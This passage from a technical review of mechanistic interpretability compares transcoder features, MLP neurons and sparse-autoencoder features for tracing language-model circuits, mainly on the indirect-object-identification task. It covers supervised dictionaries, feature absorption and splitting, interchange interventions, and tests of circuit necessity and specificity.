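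On one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron feature fired about a third as often as its neuron, and only in contexts where the neuron also fired. The transcoder may therefore be keeping only a neuron's clearest uses.

### The features that don't match a neuron

The remaining features might represent combinations of neurons that the model uses, or they might be by-products of training the transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for signs of both.

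They computed the matrix of slopes of every output with respect to every input, for both the transcoder and the MLP it imitates. On one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the two matrices had a cosine similarity of about 0.3. The similarity was the same with the neuron features alone, and about 0.05 with the other features alone. In the late layers of several Gemma models, keeping an equal number of the MLP's own neurons matched the slopes better than the full transcoder did, by 0.1 to 0.2. Attribution graphs rely on such slopes, so a path through the other features may describe the transcoder rather than the model. But the test covers only small changes to the input, and they didn't check whether those features predict the effect of larger interventions.

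They also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. In the smallest pair, with 32,000 features each, about 9,800 features appeared in both, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. In the largest pair, with a million features each, only about 22,000 appeared in both. It is hard to regard a feature as part of the model if it disappears when the transcoder is retrained.

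These results also limit the claim. In the million-feature pair, slightly more than half of the shared features were not neuron features, so wide transcoders seem to find some stable structure that single neurons lack. In the transcoders trained for this test, neuron features accounted for only 13% to 25% of activations, partly because the researchers used a stricter threshold of 0.7. The proportion therefore depends on both the transcoder's training and the threshold.

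Shabalin and Piotrowski also retested the baseline of Ameisen and colleagues, which keeps only the most active neurons. In Gemma 3 4B, this again badly damaged the model's predictions. But when they added one trained linear map after each reduced MLP, the predictions were closer to the original model's than they were with a transcoder, although the MLP outputs were still less accurate. The comparison somewhat favours neurons, because the map's training partly targeted the model's predictions, whereas ordinary transcoder training targets only the MLP's output. Still, it suggests that part of what a transcoder reconstructs has little effect on the model's predictions.

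In attribution graphs with 10 to 100 active units per token, Google's public transcoders for Gemma had higher replacement scores than neurons, but another common type of transcoder did not.

### Which units are easier to label

Circuit size is only one reason to want features. Marks and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to rate how interpretable units in Pythia-70M were, on a scale from 0 to 100:

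| Units rated | Hidden dimensions | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| The 30 with the largest effects on agreement | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| The 30 with the largest effects on the profession classifier | 36.0 | 81.5 |

Marks and colleagues removed gender-related features from their biased classifier, but because of this gap they couldn't run the same experiment with neurons, as they couldn't tell which ones to remove. The neurons here were again hidden dimensions, though, which probably exaggerates the advantage of features over MLP neurons.

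Shabalin and Piotrowski compared MLP neurons with transcoder features by showing a language model ten passages that activate one unit and ten that activate another, then asking which unit a further passage belonged to. Neurons did about as well as features when all the passages came from the top of each unit's activation range, but noticeably worse when the passages came from the whole range. A label based on a neuron's strongest activations is therefore less reliable when the neuron is only moderately active.

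One neuron in the agreement circuits shows how hard neurons can be to interpret. Neuron 12,056 in layer 19 of Llama had the highest score at the subject noun in sentences like "The secretaries near the cars". Its automatic description mentions the Portuguese word "podem" for positive activations and direct references to objects for negative ones, neither of which indicates that the neuron carries grammatical number. By reading the passages themselves, Arora and colleagues found that it is negative on plural English subjects such as "they" and positive on Spanish and Portuguese verbs meaning "to be able to".

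Transcoders are also much better at representing very specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", and looked for the unit in Gemma 3 4B that best detected each one. The passage that most strongly activated the chosen unit contained the pair in 75.6% of cases for transcoder features and 0% for neurons. Yet a classifier using a single neuron could often detect the pair, so good classification doesn't show that a unit represents the concept. This weakens their other finding that neurons matched or beat transcoders on 113 classification tasks.

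In one case study, transcoder features did resolve ambiguity. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three neurons that were active in layer 22 each had several meanings. The transcoder had features that combined two to four neurons and responded specifically to red.

### Coverage and cost

The residual stream and attention outputs have no neurons and no privileged basis, so researchers who want small units there have to use learned directions. This matters for IOI, where attention heads carry information about the names between positions. Researchers usually choose SAE features, although these have generally been no better than hidden dimensions at locating known variables.

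The drawback is the compute needed for training. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours to train on one H100, a high-end GPU. For the 9B model, with 5 million features and more training text, they estimate 3,844 hours. Once researchers have trained a transcoder for a model, they can trace as many circuits as they like, but they have to train again to follow the model through its own training. Neurons need no such training and leave no reconstruction error. Both features and neurons need labelling. For Llama's neurons, one language model generated 20 candidate descriptions per neuron, and a second helped select the best.

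### Training a model to have small circuits

A third option is to change the language model itself. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero, so each neuron had few connections and the model was less able to spread a concept over many neurons.

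The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do it with everything else fixed at its mean. The resulting circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those from an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, which gives a natural counterfactual pair. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string. Unlike a graph with frozen attention, this circuit shows why the head attends where it does.

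Researchers can also use a circuit this explicit to predict the model's mistakes. Another circuit determines whether to close one list or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. If the model works this way, a long list should dilute the signal. When Gao and colleagues tried longer lists, the complete model did start closing nested lists with too few brackets.

These sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, and the researchers have struggled to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They have therefore begun to train sparse models alongside an existing ordinary model, with learned maps that translate activations between the two. In a test with four-layer models, they gave the ordinary model a double-quoted string, moved the sparse model's quotation-mark signal towards its single-quote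 value, and translated that change back into the ordinary model's activations. The ordinary model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar edit had a weaker effect when the task was to predict the colon after "while True".

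## Whether the features match the information the model uses

A circuit with few units is easy to understand only if each unit stands for something the model uses. IOI is a good task for checking this because earlier work on attention heads has already identified the information the model uses: the correct name, the repeated name, and which of the two appears first. Researchers can build a dictionary for exactly this information and compare an SAE's features with that dictionary.

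### A dictionary built from known information

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, describe every IOI prompt by those three attributes. For an activation a at a given place in GPT-2 small, such as the output of one attention head, they compute a dictionary entry for each value of each attribute. The entry for "the answer is Mary" is

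u(answer = Mary) = (average of a over prompts whose answer is "Mary") − (average of a over all prompts)

They then approximate the activation as

a ≈ ā + u(answer) + u(repeated name) + u(order)

where ā is the overall average. They call this a supervised dictionary, because it relies on labels for the prompts. Averaging isolates each attribute because the three vary independently in the data. Among prompts with the answer "Mary", the repeated names and the two orders occur in their usual proportions, so their contributions cancel.

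To change the answer from "Mary" to "Alice" inside the model, the researchers swap one entry:

a_edited = a − u(answer = Mary) + u(answer = Alice)

Suppose the overall average is (1, 1), the average for "Mary" is (3, 1) and the average for "Alice" is (1, 2). Subtracting the overall average from each name's average gives the dictionary entries, (2, 0) for "Mary" and (0, 1) for "Alice". To change "Mary" to "Alice" in an activation of (3.2, 0.9), we subtract the first entry and add the second, which gives (1.2, 1.9). The part of the activation that the dictionary doesn't describe, (0.2, −0.1), stays the same.

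Makelov and colleagues computed entries from 20,000 prompts for the queries, keys, values and outputs of the 26 heads in the published circuit. They compared each edit with the true counterfactual patch, which inserts the activations from a prompt that contains the new name or order. They edited groups of heads together because changing one head rarely alters the prediction. In every case, the edit and the true patch led to the same next token on more than 80% of prompts. For the repeated name, this agreement is weak evidence that the edit works, because leaving the activations unchanged often agrees with the true patch nearly as well.

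Good reconstructions depend on choosing the right attributes. When the researchers described prompts by their first, second and third names instead of by the answer, the repeated name and the order, the reconstructions were poor, even though the three names determine all of those attributes. The model's activations therefore seem to represent a name's role separately from its place in the sentence.

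The entries also showed a difference between heads that the published circuit puts in the same class. Multiplying the entries in a head's queries by those in its keys shows which pairs raise or lower its attention. In name mover 10.0, the pairs for both names lower attention to the matching name, so the head relies on order to tell the two apart. It gets its information about the answer largely from name movers 9.6 and 9.9 in the layer before, which don't reduce their own attention to the answer in this way.

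### Editing with an autoencoder's features

Makelov and colleagues trained SAEs at the same places in the model and asked how many features they had to change to make the same edits. For each prompt, they computed the SAE's codes for the original and counterfactual activations. They then used a greedy search to choose at most k features to remove from the original or add from the counterfactual, aiming to bring the result as close as possible to the counterfactual activation.

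The test is generous to the SAE. It allows a different choice of features for every prompt, made with the target activation in view, and it doesn't require anyone to understand them. Even so, the SAEs did worse than the supervised dictionary:

| Dictionary | Training data | Result of the edits |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised averages | Labelled IOI prompts | Swapping one entry for another usually matches the true patch |
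| SAE trained on the task | IOI prompts | Up to six changes edit the order, but edit the answer only to a small extent |
| SAE trained on web text | 250 million activations per SAE | Often needs 32 or more changes, and 32 sometimes fail |
| SAE with random directions | IOI prompts | Much worse than the ordinary task SAE, and about as good as the web-text SAE |

The last row is a control that the 2023 patching experiment on Pythia-410M lacked. For it, the researchers fixed the dictionary's directions at their random starting values and trained only the rest of the SAE. The ordinary task SAE did much better, so it had learned directions useful for editing, and its advantage didn't come from sparsity alone.

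The web-text SAEs only matched random directions, which is a worse sign because researchers usually work with SAEs trained on general text. But the comparison is uneven, because the SAE with random directions could still learn from IOI prompts when to use each direction, while a web-text SAE has to spread its features over everything in its training data. Makelov and colleagues also hadn't tuned either kind thoroughly. When an edit with a web-text SAE did succeed, it often removed nearly everything the SAE had represented at that point, so it was close to replacing the whole activation.

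The same web-text SAEs contained many features that looked interpretable. To measure this, the researchers compared the prompts on which a feature is active with those that have some property, such as the answer "Mary". Precision is the share of the feature's active prompts that have the property, and recall is the share of prompts with the property on which the feature is active. The F1 score combines them:

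F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a feature is active on 40 prompts and the answer to 30 of them is "Mary", its precision for "Mary" is 0.75. If "Mary" is the answer to 50 prompts in total, the feature's recall is 0.6 and its F1 score is 0.67. Many features scored well for a single name or a group of names. One feature responded to answers beginning with "E", and on web text it fired just before words beginning with "E". Such features describe the prompts accurately, but exchanging a few of them often did not change the answer.

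### Better-trained dictionaries

Part of the poor result came from how the SAEs were trained. In a June 2024 follow-up, *SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda call their earlier selection of SAEs unfair to the method. They used better training techniques and chose the SAEs whose edits came closest to the counterfactual activations. They also tested gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a feature is active and how strongly, and allowed only two features to be exchanged.

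Gated SAEs now came close to the supervised dictionary, while ordinary SAEs with an L1 penalty still did much worse. TopK SAEs outperformed Gated SAEs in most comparisons, even with k fixed at 3 to match the three attributes. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025), the published version of the original paper, therefore describes the newer designs as competitive with supervised features.

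This largely reverses the first conclusion about SAEs trained on the task, but not the one about SAEs trained on web text. The improved results come from SAEs trained only on IOI prompts, which is possible only after deciding to study IOI, so a general-purpose SAE doesn't have this advantage.

The follow-up also found that edits became noticeably less accurate when the researchers chose features by their meaning, removing and adding those with the highest F1 scores for the relevant name or order, instead of using the search to choose them. Gated SAEs gave better edits than ordinary ones, but their features were slightly less similar to the supervised entries. A dictionary can therefore be good for editing without having one feature for each piece of information that a person would name.

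### Missing names and a divided position signal

Makelov and colleagues describe two ways in which an SAE's features can differ from the information in the activation. The first, which they call feature occlusion, appeared in the query vectors of head 10.0, which contain both the answer and the repeated name. Ablating either one changes the logit difference by about 0.5. The SAEs often learned a feature for nearly every possible answer, but never more than 22 features for repeated names. This gap remained when they tried dictionaries of up to 8,192 features and trained on more examples than there are combinations of names and orders.

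The supervised entries for answers are slightly longer vectors than those for repeated names, which suggests an explanation. The L1 training loss penalises squared error, so it favours long vectors more than proportionally. Suppose a component of length n points in its own direction and the penalty strength is α. The best code for it is n − α/2, and giving it a feature lowers the loss by

n² − [(α/2)² + α(n − α/2)] = (n − α/2)²

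With α = 1, a component of length 1.2 lowers the loss by 0.49 and a component of length 1 lowers it by 0.25, so a 20% difference in length nearly doubles the reduction. This calculation ignores overlap between directions, but an intervention on the activations supports the idea that length affects which features the SAEs learn. When the researchers subtracted a larger fraction of the answer's entry, the SAEs learned fewer features for answers and more for repeated names.

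An occluded name can't appear in a feature circuit under its own label, however much it affects the output. Its contribution appears in other features or in the reconstruction error instead.

The opposite problem is over-splitting, where an SAE splits one piece of information into many features. The order of the names has only two values, so two features would be enough. The SAEs for head 10.0's queries used ten or more, each active on a small set of prompts that share an order but have nothing else obvious in common. SAEs trained from different starting values or on different data found similar features more often than expected by chance, so overfitting doesn't fully explain the splitting.

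A toy model shows how training can favour features that do not match the structure of the data. Its data form two clouds in 100 dimensions, with centres at distance 2 from the origin on opposite sides and random noise around each. A simple solution has one feature per cloud. But the noise has an average squared length of 100, compared with 4 for each centre, so two features leave most of each vector unexplained. A larger dictionary can reduce the loss by also describing some of the noise. Makelov and colleagues found that even a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 features could achieve a lower loss than the best two-feature solution at every penalty strength they tested, and more data would not change this.

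Over-splitting can also make attribution scores misleading. Suppose the order of the names contributes 2.0 to the logit difference, and ten features each represent that order on a different tenth of the prompts. Averaged over all the prompts, each feature scores 0.2. A threshold of 0.5 would discard all ten, and the circuit would appear not to use order.

### When a specific feature absorbs a general one

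Splitting is more confusing when a general feature seems to exist but, for no obvious reason, doesn't activate on some inputs it should detect. Suppose an SAE has features for "female name" and "Mary", and both activate on the word "Mary", with strengths of 3 and 2. If their directions are perpendicular, their sum has length √(3² + 2²) ≈ 3.6. A single "Mary" feature pointing along that sum could represent the same vector with one active feature instead of two, and a strength of 3.6 instead of a total of 5. Training for sparsity therefore favours a dictionary in which the "Mary" feature absorbs the general one, which then doesn't activate on "Mary" even though it is a female name.

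*A is for Absorption* (2024) measures this with a simpler property, the first letter of a word, in public SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. To count the features that represent each letter, it trains classifiers on the best feature, then the best two, and so on. If adding a second feature sharply improves the F1 score, the letter is split across features, as happened for "L" but not for "N" in the paper's example. The paper then measures how often a letter's features miss words that begin with that letter because another feature has absorbed the information. Absorption was more common in wider and sparser SAEs, which researchers often choose in the hope of getting more specific features.

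Because of absorption, a patch in a counterfactual experiment can miss information that the model uses. Patching the "female name" feature at "Mary" would have no effect if the feature were already inactive there. A researcher might then conclude that gender doesn't matter to the prediction, even though the "Mary" feature carried the same information.

### What the position signal consists of

Learned features do have an advantage over a supervised dictionary, which can only contain attributes that someone thought to label. The position signal in IOI is an example. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one SAE per attention layer of GPT-2 small. Each SAE reconstructs the outputs of all twelve heads placed end to end, so a feature's direction d consists of twelve slices, one per head. The share of the feature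 that belongs to head k is

share(k) = ‖d_k‖ / Σⱼ ‖dⱼ‖

where d_k is the slice for that head. The researchers used this to look at the ten features most closely tied to each of the 144 heads, and estimated that at least 90% of the heads have several unrelated roles.

On IOI, their features indicated that the position signal depends on whether the repeated name first appeared before or after the word "and". This is plausible given the head-level circuit, in which induction heads attend to the word after the repeated name's first occurrence. If John is the repeated name, that word is "went" in "Mary and John went" and "and" in "John and Mary went", so the model can distinguish the two orders without counting names.

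The supervised dictionary couldn't have revealed this, because every sentence in its data has "and" between the two names. An entry for "the answer comes first" and an entry for "the repeated name comes after 'and'" would be the same average over the same prompts. Swapping that entry could match the true patch perfectly even if its label were wrong.

### Matching units to a variable

Mueller and colleagues made this kind of comparison the second track of their benchmark. For each task, the benchmark supplies a causal model, which is a small diagram of the steps the language model supposedly carries out. A submission then identifies the units that hold a given variable in the diagram. For multiple-choice questions, the diagram shows the language model finding the position of the correct option and then looking up that option's letter.

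An interchange intervention tests the match by making the same change in the causal model and the language model. The researcher runs the causal model on the base prompt but gives one variable its value from the counterfactual prompt, which yields a predicted answer. The researcher then runs the language model on the base prompt, but gives the units that supposedly hold the variable their values from the counterfactual prompt. The score is the proportion of prompt pairs on which the two models' answers agree. For example, suppose the correct option is third in the base prompt and first in the counterfactual prompt. If the patch changes only the position, the language model should output the letter listed first in the base prompt.

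The benchmark includes two main ways of finding the units. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a set of k perpendicular directions, collected as the columns of a matrix Q, and patches the activation h along them:

h_patched = h + QQᵀ(h′ − h)

where h′ is the counterfactual activation. Training adjusts Q until the patched model gives the answers that the causal model predicts.

The other method keeps a fixed set of units and learns which of them to patch. Each unit gets a mask value between 0 and 1, which sets how far it moves from its base value to its counterfactual value, and training pushes these values towards 0 or 1. The same procedure works for hidden dimensions, principal components and SAE features, so it allows a fair comparison between them. These are some of the results, as the percentage of answers that agreed, averaged over layers:

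| Variable | Model | DAS | Mask over hidden dimensions | Mask over SAE features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right option (science questions) | Gemma 2 2B | 76 | 63 | 54 | 43 |
| Position of the right option (simple questions) | Llama 3.1 8B | 77 | 66 | 58 | 46 |
| Whether to carry a one in addition | Llama 3.1 8B | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |
| The country a city is in | Gemma 2 2B | 57 | 53 | 49 | 49 |
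| The continent a city is on | Llama 3.1 8B | 75 | 68 | 64 | 53 |

Masks over SAE features had lower averages than masks over hidden dimensions in all 16 comparisons of this kind. At each method's best layer, SAE features scored higher three times, by one percentage point each.

This result is compatible with the circuits of Marks and colleagues, where it took thousands of hidden dimensions to match a hundred features. The circuit test rewards using few units, while a mask may include any number of them, provided they carry one variable and leave the others alone. SAE features might still allow shorter explanations. The patches also kept the base run's reconstruction error, so any part of a variable that the SAE had failed to capture stayed at its old value. The SAEs were public ones trained on general text, the kind that had done poorly on IOI.

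The benchmark's table of IOI results has no row for SAEs, so the benchmark provides no evidence about them on that task. The conclusion that SAE features don't beat hidden dimensions is based on multiple-choice questions, addition and facts about cities.

The IOI experiment does bear on what S-inhibition heads such as 8.6 pass on. Mueller and colleagues swapped the position of the repeated name, its identity, or both in the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads, and fitted the formula

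logit difference ≈ 0.048 + 2.005P + 0.768T

where P is 1 if the position signal is intact and −1 if it is inverted, and T does the same for the name's identity. With both intact the prediction is 2.82. Inverting the identity lowers it to 1.29, and inverting the position lowers it to −1.19, which confirms that position matters more, as Wang and colleagues had found.

They then looked for the parts of the heads that carry each signal and measured the mean squared error between the formula's predictions and the model's actual logit differences:

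| Units patched | Error for position | Error for the name's identity |
|---|---|---|
| Directions found by DAS | 2.20 | 2.08 |
| Mask over hidden dimensions | 2.22 | 2.35 |
| Mask over principal components | 2.24 | 2.33 |
| Best choice of whole heads | 2.45 | 2.82 |

Parts of heads match the two signals better than whole heads do, which supports looking inside a head. The errors are still large, since a squared error of 2.08 corresponds to a typical miss of about 1.4 logits, nearly as much as the 1.5-logit change that inverting the identity is supposed to produce. Some of this error is ordinary variation between prompts, which the formula ignores, so the table ranks the methods but doesn't show how good the best one is. The two signals also aren't cleanly separated between heads. The researchers assigned the identity to head 8.10, but head 7.9, from their position set, matched the identity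 equally well on its own.

### Directions that work through a dormant pathway

DAS had the best average score on most of the benchmark's variables, but it trains its directions to produce the predicted output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda warned in 2023 that such a direction can produce that output without being part of the mechanism the model normally uses.

Consider an activation with two coordinates. The first records which name is repeated, +1 for "John" and −1 for "Mary", but no later layer reads it. The second affects the output but is 0 on every IOI prompt, so that pathway is dormant. Patching the whole activation from the counterfactual run changes (1, 0) to (−1, 0) and has no effect on the answer. Now patch only along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The activation's component along v goes from 1/√2 to −1/√2, a change of −√2, and the result is

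(1, 0) − √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 0) − (1, 1) = (0, −1)

The second coordinate is now −1, a value it never takes on real IOI prompts, and the output changes. The patch uses the unread coordinate to activate a pathway that the model doesn't use for this task, so the change in output doesn't show where the model stores the repeated name, even though it appears to.

One check is to patch the whole activation as well. If this has no effect but patching one direction within it has a large effect, the direction is suspect. Another check is to patch only the part of the direction that can affect later layers. In the example, this part is the second coordinate, which is 0 in both runs, so patching it has no effect.

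Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that this definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers explanations that most researchers would accept. Networks commonly spread a variable over many units, and a direction that carries it may well include some part that later layers ignore, so finding such a part doesn't prove that the rest is dormant. Wu and colleagues also attributed the illusions reported in practice to the way Makelov, Lange and Nanda trained and evaluated the directions.

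The disagreement is partly about what a patch should show. A direction that reliably changes the output may be enough to control a model. Explaining why the model answered "Mary" also requires the activation along that direction to differ between the two prompts, in the part that later layers read. The supervised IOI dictionary is less exposed to the problem than DAS because it never uses the output to choose its directions. Its entries are differences between averages, so a coordinate that is 0 on every prompt is 0 in every entry.

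### The feature for "cryptographic keys"

A well-labelled feature can easily suggest the wrong explanation, as an audit from May 2026 illustrates. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) ran GPT-2 small on 300 IOI prompts and compared the 61 failures with the 239 successes. They used a public SAE with 24,576 features on the residual stream entering layer 8, and averaged each feature's strength over the last three tokens of the prompt.

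Feature 17,491 was the one most strongly associated with failure, and was about 56 times as strong on failed prompts as on successful ones. Its automatic label describes cryptographic keys. In 45 of the prompts the object that changes hands is "the keys", though none of the prompts have anything to do with encryption. The model failed on 93.3% of those prompts (42 of 45) and on 7.5% of the others.

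Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested whether GPT-2 confuses house keys with encryption keys in a way that disrupts its handling of the names. They removed the feature's contribution from the residual stream at every token of the 45 prompts and ran the rest of the model. If the feature caused the failures, accuracy should have risen. Instead, it fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three correct answers to two. Accuracy on the other 255 prompts didn't change.

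Two further checks counted against the feature. A classifier trained on the raw residual stream predicted failure as well as one trained on the 100 most strongly associated features (areas under the ROC curve of 0.929 and 0.927, where 0.5 is chance). When the researchers generated new prompts with other random seeds, "the keys" still caused failures 75% to 93% of the time, but feature 17,491 ranked first in only one of the five runs. Several other features were almost as strongly associated with failure, so small differences between samples changed the ranking.

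The ablation rules out only the simplest explanation, that this one feature at this layer is responsible. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi point out that several features might share the effect, or that the damage might occur in an earlier layer. The scoring also counts any first word other than the right name as a failure, so a model that continued "gave the keys to" with "the" would fail without preferring the wrong name. Comparing the logits of the two names on these 45 prompts would show whether the word "keys" disrupts the choice between the names or just makes some other word more likely.

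## Testing whether an attribution is valid

After Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi ablated the "cryptographic keys" feature and generated new prompts, it no longer looked like a cause of GPT-2's failures. A reviewer can run similar checks on any circuit or ranked list of features. It makes sense to start with the easiest checks, because there is little point in running elaborate tests on a circuit that fails on new sentences.

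### New prompts

Measuring faithfulness again on held-out prompts can show that a circuit does not do the task in general, since some units score highly only because of quirks in the original prompts. The test can detect these units only if the new prompts lack those quirks. For example, using new names in the same template can reveal units that depend on particular names, but detecting units that depend on the template requires changing the template too.

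A circuit can also pass on average even though different prompts rely on different parts of it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) measured how consistent the important units are from one prompt to the next. The tests used IOI and five other tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science questions. The five models were from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, each with at most 4 billion parameters.

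For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored every unit and selected the top 10%. The task's circuit consisted of the units that appeared in at least half of these selections. They did this once with components (attention heads and whole MLP blocks) and once with MLP neurons. They define reuse as

reuse = average over prompts i of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

where Cᵢ is the selection for prompt i and S is the task's circuit. Suppose three prompts give the selections {a, b, c, d}, {a, b, c, e} and {a, b, f, g}. Units a, b and c each appear in at least half of them, so they form the circuit, and reuse is (3/4 + 3/4 + 2/4) / 3 = 2/3.

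Median reuse was 88.6% for components and 3.9% for neurons with EAP-IG scores, and 78.4% and 4.5% with RelP scores. Random selections would give a reuse of zero, because each unit would appear in about 100 of the 1,000 selections and none would reach 500. Chance therefore doesn't explain the neurons that recur, but they make up only a small part of the selection for any one prompt.

### Features that matter on a minority of prompts

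Low reuse of features across prompts is a problem for any method that averages scores over prompts before choosing a circuit. A feature that decides the answer on only a few prompts can have too low an average to be included, as can also happen with over-split features.

An experiment on first letters shows how this can happen. A small Gemma model received prompts containing a few examples, such as "Tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a word that begins with "E". The output measure was the logit of "E" minus the average logit of the other 25 letters. Averaged over 5,000 prompts, two SAE features in layer 5 scored about ten times as high as any other, so someone building a small circuit would probably keep those two and ablate the rest. But on about 20% of the prompts, including one with the token "Env", a third feature scored highest.

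The omitted feature was rarely a near-copy of the other two. Its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.025 with one of them in only 6% of these cases, compared with nearly a quarter of all features in the dictionary. Absorption might explain this, if a feature for a specific word takes over from the general "starts with E" feature. The omitted features might instead be backups that become active when the main two do not. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The 20% is not an error rate, because the experiment relied on gradient scores and did not test how often a two-feature circuit would output the wrong letter.

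### Ablating the circuit, the rest of the model and a random control

A circuit with low faithfulness is not sufficient for the task, and if its completeness score is far from zero, the model does not need it. A drop in performance after ablating the circuit is harder to interpret, because removing any large part of a model does some damage. Researchers therefore also need to ablate random sets of the same number of units. If ablating a random set does equal damage, the drop is not evidence that the circuit's units matter more than others.

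Li and Subramani build this control into their measure of necessity:

necessity = (accuracy without the control set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the full model

The control set contains the same number of units of each type as the circuit, all drawn from outside it. If the full model gets every answer right, and accuracy is 90% without the control set and 30% without the circuit, necessity is 0.6.

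On 200 held-out prompts per task, component circuits had an average necessity of 0.56 with EAP-IG but only 0.11 with RelP. Neuron circuits averaged about 0.5 with both methods. Replacing activations with means instead of zeros led to the same conclusions.

The controls can't have been fully matched to every circuit. In Gemma 2 2B, the EAP-IG circuit for IOI contains about 21 of the model's 26 MLP blocks, which leaves only about five for a control set drawn from outside the circuit. Such circuits may therefore score high on necessity partly because their controls do less damage than properly matched ones would.

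IOI was also an exception among the neuron circuits, because ablating its circuit left accuracy on the task unchanged. This fits the head-level account, in which attention heads perform most of the computation. The result shows that these neurons are not necessary for choosing the name, but they may still contribute to it, because accuracy can stay the same even when the logit difference falls sharply.

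Most SAE features are inactive on any given prompt, so a random control set will often contain nothing to remove, and almost any active set will look important by comparison. A fair control set must match the candidate features in how often and how strongly they are active.

### A second scoring method

If a circuit describes the model, another reasonable way of scoring units should find much the same circuit. Li and Subramani compared the circuits from EAP-IG and RelP using the Jaccard index:

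overlap(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

For the same task, the two methods' circuits had an average overlap of 0.23 when built from components and 0.16 when built from neurons. At an overlap of 0.23, two 20-unit circuits would share only seven or eight units. EAP-IG's component circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, or about 14 units out of 20. The choice of scoring method therefore affected a component circuit more than the choice of task did.

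On IOI in Gemma 2 2B, EAP-IG's circuit is 95% MLP blocks, while RelP's is 81% attention heads. RelP's circuit looks more like the one that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. But RelP assigns no attribution to changes in where a head attends, which are the central step in that circuit.

The disagreement refutes any claim that either method recovers the only circuit for the task, but it doesn't show which method is wrong. Both circuits might work if the model has redundant mechanisms. RelP also evaluates its gradients on the counterfactual run, while EAP-IG evaluates them along a path between the two runs. A reviewer could patch a sample of the disputed units one at a time and check which method's scores are closer to the measured effects, but this would miss units whose effects appear only when they are patched together.

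### Other tasks

A circuit that passes every test on one task may still consist of parts that the model needs for every task. Ablating it on other tasks can show that it is not specific to the behaviour. Li and Subramani define the specificity gap as the drop in a task's accuracy when they ablate its own circuit, minus the average drop in that same accuracy when they ablate the circuits of the other five tasks. If ablating the IOI circuit lowered IOI accuracy by 60 points and ablating the other circuits lowered it by 58 on average, the gap would be 2 points.

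Component circuits had an average gap of 0.7 points with EAP-IG and 5.4 with RelP, so ablating another task's circuit did nearly as much damage as ablating the task's own. Neuron circuits had gaps of 29.4 and 26.8 points, and these circuits hardly overlapped between tasks, except for the two sets of science questions.

The component result partly reflects how many MLP blocks EAP-IG selects. A model that loses four fifths of its MLP blocks will probably fail at almost any task, whichever one the circuit was meant for. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six EAP-IG circuits share 17 components, 14 of which are MLP blocks. One of the other three is an attention head that attends 7.9 times as much to the start-of-text marker as to the body of the prompt.

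Li and Subramani also ablated only the components in one task's circuit that were not in another's. Ablating the components exclusive to addition removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, including IOI, ablating the exclusive components harmed performance on other tasks at least about as much as on the task itself.

SAE features might have combined the consistency of components with the specificity of neurons. Li and Subramani tested this in Gemma 2 2B, with public SAEs on the residual stream after every layer. They held the reconstruction errors at their base values, so only the features changed. These are the results with EAP-IG, averaged over the six tasks unless the table gives a range:

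| Units | Size of the circuit | Reuse | Specificity gap, as a share of baseline accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | about 23 | 91% to 100% | −0.2% |
| MLP neurons | 2,242 | 9.4% | 29.7% |
| SAE features | 226 | 17.3% | 28.3% |

Features were similar to neurons on both measures. They were reused slightly more, mostly because of addition, where reuse rose from 4% to 41%. Dictionaries with four times as many features gave similar or slightly lower reuse on the three tasks the researchers retested.

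The feature circuits were about a tenth the size of the neuron circuits and had similar effects, but some of the difference in size comes from the selection rule. The top 10% of neurons is taken from all 239,616 in the model, which gives about 24,000 per prompt, while the top 10% of features is taken only from those with a non-zero score, which gives about 1,000 to 3,000 per prompt.

Ablating all 256 features in the IOI feature circuit left accuracy at 100%. When Li and Subramani instead ablated each prompt's own top 10% of features, the log-probability of the correct name fell by 12 to 20, making it at least 160,000 times less probable. They conclude that the features common to many IOI prompts represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from prompt to prompt. This is plausible, since a feature for "Mary" is no use in a sentence about Alice and Bob. But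 removing more than a thousand high-scoring features might ruin almost any prediction, so the second ablation needs its own matched control.

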